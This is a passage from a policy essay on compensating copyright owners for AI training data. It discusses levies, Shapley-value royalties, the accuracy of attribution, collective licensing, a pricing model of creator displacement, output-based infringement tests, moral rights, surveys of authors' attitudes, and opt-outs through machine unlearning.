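Some developers may accept a levy in return for knowing what they owe. Mistral, a French AI company, called for a European content levy in 2026, according to *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) by the think tank Open Future. Open Future published its own plan in November for a collective payment tied to training. The plan would rely on copyright law and also on EU rules about access to the European market, which could help to cover models trained abroad.

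Developers would probably pass on part of the cost. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) found that a compulsory licence was the best policy option under most of the assumptions it tested, but that AI users would bear much of the royalty. The royalty would then act as a tax on people who use chatbots, as Macaulay said copyright was a tax on readers.

### The Shapley value

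A fairer division might pay each owner according to what her works added to the model. Suppose a model trained only on A's books would earn $6 million, one trained only on B's would earn $4 million, and one trained on both would earn $8 million. The last figure is less than $10 million because the model would learn some of the same things from both sets of books. If A's books are added first, they add $6 million and B's add $2 million. If B's are added first, each set adds $4 million. The Shapley value averages each owner's contribution over both orders, so A receives $5 million and B receives $3 million.

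For any number of owners, the formula for owner i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of owners, S is a group of owners that does not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the group's works. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket gives the share of all joining orders in which exactly the owners in S come before i, and the second gives the value i adds by joining them. For A, this is ½ × 6 + ½ × (8 − 4) = 5.

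A simpler method pays each owner the value the model would lose without their works. It gives A $4 million and B $2 million, leaving $2 million unassigned. It works especially badly for similar works. If a model would be worth $6 million with either of two thrillers or with both, removing one of the two changes nothing. Neither author then gets paid, while the Shapley value gives them $3 million each.

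The Shapley value does not settle how much the owners should receive as a group, because the developer also contributes staff and computers. If the developer counts as a third participant, and the books earn nothing without its contribution, the same formula gives the developer about $4.33 million, A about $2.33 million and B about $1.33 million. Both calculations are correct, so someone still has to decide who counts as a contributor.

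Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, adapt the Shapley formula to models that produce text or images. They start from an output, such as a generated painting, and measure how probable it would be under models trained on works from different groups of copyright owners. If adding a painter's pictures makes the output much more probable, the painter earns a larger part of the revenue from it. They then convert the Shapley values into percentages called royalty shares. In their experiments on artwork, the method identified the most relevant sources.

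An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group of owners. Ten owners require 1,024 models, and twenty require more than a million. Training GPT-4 once reportedly took three months. Chaimanowong therefore considers the method practical only for dividing revenue among a few large data providers. It could set the shares of ten publishers, for example, but each publisher would then need some other way to divide its share among thousands of authors.

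Researchers have developed shortcuts. Some estimate the Shapley values while the model trains. Others, called influence functions, estimate how the model would change if one work had slightly more weight in training. Researchers still dispute whether influence functions work on large generative models. Owners and developers would also have to agree on what to measure, because a book can make an output more probable without making it more valuable to a customer.

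### How accurate is attribution?

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the training data contributed to an output. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these estimates are good enough to set musicians' royalties. They trained Stable Audio Open, a music generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists. They also trained 22 other versions, each without one artist's catalogue, and generated 200 pieces of music. If a version without an artist's catalogue predicted a piece much less accurately than the full model did, the catalogue had contributed a lot to that piece. They then compared these results with the scores from two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

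Both methods detected a real but weak signal. They were about equally good at ranking the artists' contributions, but the sizes of their scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores would cancel out a uniform error, but the errors varied between artists. Some scores pointed in the wrong direction, for six of the 22 artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK. Two companies could therefore pay the same musician very different amounts, even if their methods did equally well in a ranking test.

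Zhang and colleagues modelled a contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue attributed to an artist, to work out how accurate the attribution scores must be to justify royalties. Musicians in the model dislike unpredictable income, and inaccurate scores make royalties less predictable. The suggested royalty rate is the accuracy of the scores divided by the musician's aversion to risk. For a musician with a risk aversion of 2, perfectly accurate scores would justify a rate of 50%. At the accuracy typical of the 22 artists, the rate falls to about 2%, and almost all of the payment should be a fixed fee.

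Of the two methods, only D-TRAK gave any artist scores accurate enough for a royalty to be clearly better than a fee. That artist was a classical musician with 31 tracks, and the result held only for someone with little aversion to risk. A second experiment, with melodies and harmonies from 100 artists and two other attribution methods, found no artist for whom a royalty was clearly better. Zhang and colleagues estimate that closing half of the gap between current methods and perfect attribution would require a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

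These experiments were small compared with commercial music services, and the threshold depends on the contract model. In this model, a company that cared only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, because with royalties it would have to compensate musicians for the extra risk. The royalty rates apply only if someone, such as a regulator, also wants payments to reflect contributions. The test also removed only one catalogue at a time, so the problem of the two similar thrillers applies here too.

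Attribution gets harder as datasets grow. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* examined the type of model behind many image generators and concluded that tracing an output to a single training image, person or artist is practically impossible. The link between outputs and these sources had already weakened considerably at 10,000 to 100,000 training images, and some commercial models use around a billion. The study does not rule out attribution to large groups of images, which could help an agency claim a share for all its photographers.

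For text, people have not even agreed on what deserves attribution. A chatbot's answer may combine a fact from a newspaper, a phrase from a blog and grammar learned from millions of sources. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) write that the field has "more questions than answers", including the question of which elements need attribution.

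The results favour fixed fees for now, but they do not show that every owner should get the same fee. Zhang and colleagues argue that in a voluntary scheme with uniform terms, the musicians who can earn the most elsewhere leave first, often including those with the most distinctive styles. An agency could instead vary fees by sales or library loans. Those figures already exist, though they measure a work's popularity with people rather than its usefulness to a model.

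### Can collective licensing work for training?

With any of these formulas, someone has to find the owners, collect the money and pay it out. Pamela Samuelson doubts that a collective licence, one licence covering many owners' works, can do this for AI training. She examined the idea in a July 2026 paper in the journal *PNAS*. *At the boundary*, the introduction to the journal's special feature on law and AI (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), reports that she considers two versions. In one, the law gives owners a right to payment. In the other, developers pay a levy when they commercialise a model.

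Samuelson's main objection is that the transaction costs would be prohibitive. Large publishers may succeed in negotiating licences, but individual authors face costs that make collective licensing infeasible without some intervention. A legislature could intervene by making the licence compulsory, as the Indian committee proposed. That would remove the cost of getting each author's agreement, but not the cost of finding each author to pay them.

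Stephens argues for licensing in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, but lists further objections that Samuelson raised in an earlier *UCLA Law Review* article. They include the number of creators, possibly billions, and the risk that administrators would take most of the money. It is also unclear whether a developer should pay once or each time it trains a new model. New companies would have to pay for material that established developers had already taken for free.

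Stephens answers that collecting societies are already adapting their licences to AI, but none of the three licences he describes covers the training of generative models. The American and Australian ones let a company's own staff use copyrighted material with AI tools, and the British one covers text and data mining. These examples show that a society can add new uses to an existing contract with known customers, which is much easier than licensing an entire training dataset. Stephens also acknowledges that no existing society covers every kind of work. The Copyright Board of Canada lists 36 societies, and a general-purpose chatbot may use works from most of their fields.

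Other supporters have more direct evidence. In April 2025, British societies representing authors and publishers announced a collective licence for generative AI training, which they hoped to offer that summer, according to The Guardian's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid* (2025). The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists AI licences, including collective ones. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) says companies that do not want to pay are "inaccurately arguing" that collective licensing cannot succeed for AI. The Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) points out that collective licensing began with musical performances in the nineteenth century and later spread to books and films. The center sells such licences, so it would benefit if developers bought them.

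Sag argues that ASCAP's system for licensing public performances of songs does not transfer to language models. A radio station can report which songs it played, and a collecting society can count each performance. But training on millions of works adjusts the same weights, and the model's answers don't come with a list of the works behind them. A society could still divide the money by sales or loans, as the British library scheme does, but those figures would not measure how much the model used each work.

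New technology may reduce the cost of reaching small websites. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes RSL, a standard that lets publishers attach machine-readable licence terms to their web pages. A collective organisation then negotiates with AI companies and collects royalties for the publishers that join. A blogger could use the system without hiring a lawyer. Like the European opt-out, it does not help owners who do not know about it.

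Collective licensing is most feasible for books, journals and recorded music, because publishers, record companies and collecting societies already know whom to pay. It is least feasible for forum posts and amateur photographs, whose owners are the hardest to find and would receive the smallest payments. Developers sometimes cite this difficulty to argue against paying for professional works too. But a licence that covered only professional works would leave developers without permission to use most of the web, so they would still need a legal exception for the rest.

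### Can payment cost a creator her customers?

Payment also affects how companies set prices. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website that sells creators' pictures alongside an image generator trained on those pictures, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. It compares two rules. Without payment, the site trains on every picture it sells and keeps all the revenue from the generator. With payment, creators may opt out of training, and those who take part get a share of that revenue.

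The site in the model has two creators, one better than the other. Customers vary in taste, and a picture is worth less to someone whose taste is far from its creator's style. The generator can match any customer's taste exactly. The site sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for generated images. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves the site and takes her training data with her.

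The table below applies the equations to one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 customers. A customer values a picture that perfectly matches their taste at $70 if the better creator made it, $40 if the weaker creator did, and $55 if the generator did. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their own sales. Where the site pays for training, they also split 30% of the generator's revenue equally. The table shows incomes before costs.

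| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated image | None sold | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better creator's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Generator's customers | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Better creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
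| Site's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

If the site doesn't pay creators for training, it keeps the full $55 from a generated image but only 70% of $35.10 from a creator's picture. It therefore has a reason to raise the price of the creators' pictures, so that more customers use the generator. But the weaker creator needs $516 to cover her costs, and sales are her only income. If she left, the generator would lose half its training data and produce worse images. The site therefore keeps the price of her pictures just low enough for her to earn $516.

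With payment, she earns $7,631 from the generator even if nobody buys her pictures, so the site no longer has to protect her sales. It then raises the price of both creators' pictures to $62.50. Her income rises almost fifteenfold, but she loses all her customers because nobody will pay that much for a picture worth at most $40. This happens even though the generator's quality and cost are the same as without payment.

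The change reduces the total value customers receive beyond what they pay from about $6,200 to about $280, because the creators' pictures cost more and the generator's images are priced at their full value to customers. The gains to creators outweigh the losses to customers and the site, since more people end up with a picture that suits them. In this example the site would not choose to pay, because its profit falls by about $4,000. If creators had higher costs, the site would have to lower the price of their pictures to keep those creators, and sharing the generator's revenue could become the cheaper option.

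Better AI strengthens the effect. If the site pays for training, the better creator also loses her remaining customers once generated images match the quality of her pictures. Both creators then earn money only from training payments, which keep rising as the generator improves. If the site doesn't pay, neither creator loses any more sales as the generator improves.

### Which assumptions drive the result?

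The most important assumption is that creators can take their training data with them when they leave a site. This fits a site with renewable licences or a constant need for new pictures, but not a developer that already has a permanent copy of a novel. Kadrey cannot remove *Sandman Slim* from Llama by leaving a website, so Meta has no reason to protect his sales, whether or not it pays him. Luo and colleagues accept that if the site could keep old training data permanently, it would have less reason to protect creators' sales when it does not pay them. Their main example of payment causing harm would then largely disappear.

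In the model, the site also sets the price of both products. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, so paying authors would not let it raise the price of their books to push readers towards ChatGPT. The model also has only two creators, so the generator suffers serious damage if either leaves. A site with millions of photographers would hardly notice losing one, so it would have little reason to preserve her sales. The model therefore applies better to picture agencies bargaining with important suppliers than to a national levy for authors.

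Two other assumptions affect the strength of the result. The first is that the generator in the table gives customers what they want without any effort. If writing a suitable prompt took effort that each customer valued at more than about $36, the weaker creator would regain some customers even with payment. The second assumption, that the money is split equally, favours the weaker creator. If the site divided it according to the quality of each creator's pictures, about $2,080 would move from her to the better creator, but prices and customers would stay the same. If her pictures added very little to the generator, a payment based on contribution might not cover her costs, and she might leave.

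Luo and colleagues' model does not cover how much new work creators would produce, a question they leave open. Chaimanowong's model approaches that question differently. Creators posting to a site can make a work by hand at some cost or generate one for free, and the site can't tell which they did. The generator produces too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. Chaimanowong finds that extra payments to some creators can lead to more valuable handmade work and raise the site's profit. These payments are for newly posted works, while those in Luo's model are for the use of works as training data. If a government wants people to keep making and selling new pictures, the design of the payment may matter as much as the amount.

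### Regulating outputs instead

Some economists and policy writers would leave training free and protect creators when a model generates output. Biga argues that training may not be the most effective stage to protect them, because copyright still applies to what a model generates. Under current law, protecting only output helps few authors, because a chatbot can imitate a novelist's style without infringing.

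*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a broader test. An output would infringe a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. The paper illustrates the problem with a short passage in which ChatGPT imitates Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. A reader would immediately recognise the style, although the passage does not appear in the novel.

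In a simple version of their model, novels differ only in how dark they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an AI can write anything between the lightest and darkest novels it has trained on. It trains on four novels, at 0, 3, 4 and 10. Without the novel at 10, it could write nothing darker than 4, so under the test any output between 4 and 10 infringes that novel. Likewise, any output lighter than 3 infringes the novel at 0. Outputs between 3 and 4 infringe none of the novels, because the AI could still produce them after losing any one of the four. If the AI also trains on a newly published novel at 9, only outputs darker than 9 still infringe the novel at 10.

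The test therefore rewards authors for being unlike everyone else. Liang and Lu prove that its long-run effect depends on how often highly unusual works appear. If they are extremely rare, a growing collection eventually offers several ways to produce almost every output, and nearly all outputs become free to use. If they keep appearing often enough, some outputs may still infringe however large the collection gets.

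This test gives novelists in crowded genres very little. Two authors with similar styles would each lose their claim because the model could have learned the style from the other, although a Shapley calculation would pay both. Even McCarthy might have no claim over an imitation of *The Road* if the model could learn his style from his other novels. The test would also be hard to apply in court, because it requires knowing what a model would have done without one particular work. Proving this exactly would require training another model, and the attribution studies give little reason to trust estimates made without retraining.

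The economist Joshua Gans would base compensation on creators' losses instead. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the plan Gans published in October 2026. Developers could train on any work without permission and would no longer face statutory damages for training copies. After a company released a model, a creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover the difference between what she would have earned if the AI had never existed and what she actually earned.

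This standard would spare a novelist from having to show how much of the harm came from unlicensed training, as she might under Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution. But she would still have to prove what she would have earned in a world without AI. Brinsa objects that the novelist would have to pay an expert to do this after losing the income. If she lost $20,000 and the expert charged $30,000, the claim would not be worth bringing. A group of authors could share the cost, but a court would then need a way to divide the award.

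Gans's earlier work, which Liang and Lu summarise, explains why he prefers payment after the fact for large models. If a developer trains a small model on an identifiable collection, it can negotiate with the owners, and copyright encourages them to create more. A developer training a large model on much of the web cannot negotiate with every owner, and Gans finds that copyright may then do more harm than good.

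### Small developers and open models

For small developers, the form of a fee matters as much as its size. A flat fee of $17 for each of ten million works would cost $170 million before a developer had sold anything. That equals 1% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, but few start-ups or universities could pay it. Under a 1% levy on revenue, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would owe $10,000. A levy on current revenue would also charge established companies for models they had already trained, which partly answers Samuelson's concern that new companies would pay for what their rivals took for free.

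Keeping records can be a burden even when the fee is low. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that a Californian bill requiring developers to list the registered works they train on would entrench the largest companies. The U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and a picture found online often lacks reliable information about its owner. The bill would not charge a fee, but a fee per work would require much the same records, while a levy that paid owners according to sales or loans would not require them.

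Individual licensing may be worse for small developers than either kind of fee. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that relying on licences for scientific literature could leave only a few rich institutions able to build models, because a few publishers control so many of the papers. Academics rarely receive money from their papers, so the public would lose out without most academics gaining a stronger incentive to write. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, also object to technology companies locking up data through exclusive agreements. A compulsory licence would prevent this by offering every developer the same terms, which is why Congress chose one when Aeolian threatened to monopolise piano rolls.

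Each of these formulas is hard to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. A university that gives its model away has no revenue from it, so a levy on revenue would collect nothing. A royalty on each output would not work either, because the university can't see what people generate on their own computers. If it had to pay a flat fee in advance, it might not release the model.

A government could exempt free models from the levy but charge the companies that earn money from them, so that a large company could not avoid paying by building its product on an exempt model. The charge would fall on firms that had not trained the model and might not know which works it had used, so they could pay into a common fund but could not work out what they owed each author.

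## What would payment without permission leave unanswered?

Even if a government paid a fair rate to every creator whose work a developer used for training, some creators would still object because nobody had asked them, their names had disappeared or a machine now imitated them. Policymakers rarely address these complaints. The forty laws, rulings and policy documents that Kochetkov examined frame the problem "almost exclusively in economic terms", and none applies authors' moral rights, such as the right to be named, to training data. Kochetkov chose and coded the documents alone, so another researcher might have sorted some passages differently, but would be less likely to disagree that the documents never apply moral rights to training data.

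| Complaint | Legal basis today | Could money settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use against the author's wishes | Copyright, if training needs permission | Not for an author who would refuse any sum |
| Missing credit | Moral rights in many countries, untested for training | Partly |
| Distortion or false attribution | Copyright and moral rights | Only for past harm |
| Imitation of style | Usually none | Lost income only |
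| Use of private material | Copyright, sometimes data protection | Rarely |
| Use of sacred or communal works | Often none | Only if the community is willing to sell |
| Copying from pirate sites | Copyright | Mostly |

### Authors who would refuse any sum

*Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington et al., 2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors at the end of 2024. Of these, 79% said they would not let developers train on their existing works, with or without payment, and 77% said the same about future works. About half of those who would agree for money wanted at least $1,000 per work.

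Liang and colleagues suggest that if the refusals were purely commercial, authors would have been more willing to license older works. But some of the refusals may still be about income, because a model trained on a novelist's old books could compete with her next one. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought it at least possible that AI would replace or substantially reduce some of their current paid work.

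British writers seemed more open to a deal. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. They did not necessarily oppose training, but they wanted to be asked for permission (91%), paid fairly (96%) and credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. The society collects money for writers, so its members may be more comfortable with licensing than other authors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports similar answers from more than 850 academic authors, most of whom did not oppose generative AI but wanted consent, attribution and compensation.

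Another British survey helps to reconcile these results. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* covers 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing professionals, surveyed between February and May 2025. Under an opt-out system, 93% of the novelists would "probably" or "definitely" opt out, yet 48% wanted a union or society to handle AI licences for them. Many of those who would opt out are therefore probably willing to sell licences.

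None of these surveys shows how many authors would turn down real money. People who dislike AI had more reason to respond, and those who said no gave up no money by doing so. Owners claimed payment for 91% of the books in the *Bartz* settlement, but that money was for past copying, which they could no longer prevent. Some authors do refuse. Daniel Kibblesmith turned down the HarperCollins offer, and *Don’t train your model on my novel* finds that a sizeable minority of recent novels have notices on their copyright pages forbidding AI training, although these notices probably have no legal force.

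For some artists, the purpose of the use matters more than the price. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports what 252 artists considered fair compensation. About 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used their work for profit, and another 20% would donate their work freely. Only 9% chose a flat fee. A levy on AI revenue would not meet the first group's condition, because it pays artists only when a company earns money from AI.

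*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) found similar distinctions in interviews with 20 designers, writers and programmers. All of them wanted payment for training, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. One designer did not mind a model learning from what he made for his employer but would be "mad" if someone profited from his personal projects. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with training for now but would become much more reluctant if the tools became good enough to threaten his job prospects. Twenty interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they show why a single yes or no to training may not be enough. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) likewise argues that licences, payments and opt-outs give owners only limited influence over training.

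The principled objection rests on copyright, and a set price would take away the power to refuse.

### Credit and missing names

In the Authors Guild's *90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated for AI Training*, 86% of respondents wanted credit, almost as many as the 90% who wanted payment. Useful credit is hard to give because a list of several million authors would bring none of them much recognition, and current attribution methods cannot reliably trace an ordinary AI answer to particular books.

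Some of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed did not want credit. One writer thought nobody would know her name anyway. A designer worried that a far-right group might generate images with a model trained on his work. A rule on credit would therefore have to let creators decline it.

Developers can also remove names before training. Anthropic stripped headers from the books it prepared, and Kochetkov reports that, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, people sometimes deliberately delete copyright information from datasets. It is unclear whether this violates an author's right to be named. *Who Owns the Output* (2025) points out that EU copyright directives cover only economic rights and leave moral rights to each country. A French court could therefore find that a developer followed the EU's text and data mining rules but still violated the author's moral rights. One difficulty for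 such a claim is that the public never sees the training file that omits the author's name.

American authors have less to rely on. Wührl and colleagues note that no federal law comprehensively sets out remedies for violations of moral rights. A separate US statute forbids anyone to remove copyright information if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help someone infringe, so the dispute returns to whether training infringes copyright.

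Payment could compensate an author for paid work she lost because nobody saw her name, but it would not give her recognition. When a chatbot fetches and summarises an article, the company running it knows the source and can easily name it. A government could require the company to name the source as well as pay.

### Distorted works and false names

When the regional court in Munich ruled for the music society GEMA against OpenAI, it rejected one of GEMA's claims (LG München I, 2025). ChatGPT had credited songwriters with garbled versions of their songs, and GEMA argued that this violated their personality rights. The court reasoned that the false credits affected only the songwriters' professional lives, and that the effects were not serious enough to justify protection, as social stigma might be.

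The court did not decide whether the garbled lyrics were unlawful distortions, because ordinary copyright law already required OpenAI to stop producing them. It added that an author's separate claim to have their name removed matters only when they have to tolerate the altered version or want to allow it. A compulsory licence that covered a model's output would force songwriters to tolerate altered versions, so they would need moral rights that they can now mostly do without. A licence limited to training would leave them free to stop the output.

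Some novelists in the Cambridge study had found books on Amazon under their names that they had not written. British law already gives authors a right against false attribution, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Compensation could cover lost sales, but readers would keep blaming the novelists for the fake books until someone took them down.

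### Imitation of style

More than half of the Australian authors thought AI output was likely to recognisably reflect a particular creator's work. Copyright does not protect style, and artists disagree about whether it should. Of the 252 artists, 44% thought that AI art in their style should be their property, while 36% disagreed. Artists have reason to be cautious about owning a style, because many learn by imitating others and could face claims themselves. More of the artists, 81%, wanted developers to disclose their training data.

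Famous people have some protection under other laws. In 2023 the song "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-generated vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, drew over nine million views and streams before it was taken down. The UK Government suggests that popular artists might win a claim for "passing off", which forbids a business to mislead customers about who made a product. The claimant must have a reputation and suffer damage, and a little-known illustrator would probably not have enough of a reputation. A label saying "AI-generated" might also defeat the argument that customers were misled. Denmark and the Netherlands have proposed new rights over digital replicas of people, but these cover a person's voice, appearance or performance and would not protect a novelist's style.

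Most complaints about style therefore currently have no legal basis. A payment scheme could make up for lost commissions if it could identify whom a model had imitated, but it would not help an illustrator who hates seeing her style in political propaganda.

### Private, sacred and communal works

Copyright covers private works such as unpublished diaries as well as published novels, and data protection law may also apply if a diary identifies living people. If a model reproduces private material, payment cannot make it secret again. A rule that developers may use only works they can lawfully access would keep out stolen diaries, but it would not help someone who posted a family photograph for friends and forgot to restrict access.

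Writers can also publish openly and still expect a limited audience. *FicSim* (2025) describes fan fiction authors' dismay at learning that some fan fiction was in Common Crawl, a large web archive used for training. Lawyers for the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own argued before the U.S. Copyright Office that these authors should be able to opt out. The authors post their stories there for free, so a royalty would not replace income they had expected.

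Kyi and colleagues trace the slogan "consent, credit and compensation" to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property. Copyright protects such property poorly because it normally requires an identifiable author and eventually expires. A song that Nuu-chah-nulth families have passed down for generations may have no copyright owner, even if custom strictly limits who may sing it. A developer could then train on the song without owing anyone a royalty.

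Paying the singer on an old recording could also send the money to the wrong person. Payment can settle the complaint where custom lets someone sell the right to use a work, as Crow owners sold ceremonial medicines, but not where custom forbids outsiders to use it at all.

### Works from pirate sites

Complaints about piracy have the clearest basis in copyright and are the easiest to settle with money. Judge Alsup wrote in *Bartz* that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for having stolen it, though Judge Chhabria was more lenient in a different case. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* argues that later filters or attempts to make a model forget a work do not excuse unlawful copying.

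The penalty for pirating a book has to exceed the normal rate for training on it. Otherwise, a developer risks nothing by taking the book first and paying only if someone finds out.

In a resolution of March 2026, according to Kochetkov, members of the European Parliament opposed a global licence to train in exchange for a flat payment but called for payment for past uses. The member who drafted the report suggested an immediate fee of 5 to 7% of global turnover. The resolution is not binding, but its distinction between past and future use makes sense, because an author can still refuse future training but can only seek a remedy for past training.

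### Can developers afford refusals?

Supporters of a set price say that a right to refuse would let a few owners hold up a use that depends on millions of works. One refusal does little damage, but the loss would be much larger if most authors refused, as the Australian survey suggests they might. Yet authors who never intend to sell are not holding out for a better price. To justify overriding them, supporters would have to argue that the public needs better models more than authors need control over their work.

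Asking every owner for permission also takes a lot of work. *FicSim* contacted each fan author individually, answered questions and let authors withdraw at any time. A small research team can do this for a modest dataset, but not for much of the web. That is a good reason to let developers use works whose owners stay silent or cannot be found, but not to let them ignore an owner who has already said no.

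A second reply is that authors have often sold the right to refuse. Kochetkov notes that many working authors have transferred their copyright to publishers, record labels or studios. A permission rule would let those companies decide. One programmer told Kyi and colleagues that employees "can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". The reply is weaker for novels because, as Meta found, authors generally keep the right to license them for training. In the Authors Guild survey, 67% of writers did not know whether their contracts covered AI. Authors may also keep moral rights after selling their copyright. British authors can waive these rights but cannot transfer them, and French law lets authors withdraw a work if their views change.

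An opt-out could satisfy people who object on principle without a general ban. In March 2026 British ministers gave up their preference for a copyright exception that required no payment but let creators opt out. In their report, they warned that small creators were the least likely to opt out. Adding a set payment would reduce this problem, because a novelist who had never heard of the system would at least be owed money, though she would still lose her chance to refuse.

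### Opting out after training

An opt-out works best before training starts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) explains that deleting a work from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The surest way to remove the work's influence is to train a new model without it, which is expensive. Even then, the new model could learn much about *Sandman Slim* from reviews and fan discussions.

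Researchers are looking for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), whose authors include Mark Lemley, describes two aims for them: removing a work's effect from the weights and stopping a model from producing certain output. A filter can help with the second aim. It may satisfy a songwriter who does not want ChatGPT to repeat her lyrics, but not a novelist who wants no part in building the model. *No Encore* reports a first attempt to use unlearning as an opt-out for a music generator. Its results are preliminary, and the paper describes how hard it is to remove music without making the model worse.

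Google told the French competition authority that its opt-out was "only valid for the future" and that websites it had already used "cannot be removed from the corresponding models". But a later model can leave them out. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months. The court refused to give OpenAI that long to comply because the company had known about GEMA's complaint for more than a year.

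A company that regularly replaces its models could honour an author's objection in the next one at little extra cost. It would have to remove every copy of the work from its dataset and avoid training the new model on the old one's output. This would not change models that people have already downloaded, so an author who objects after such a release can seek only money for the use of her work in that model.
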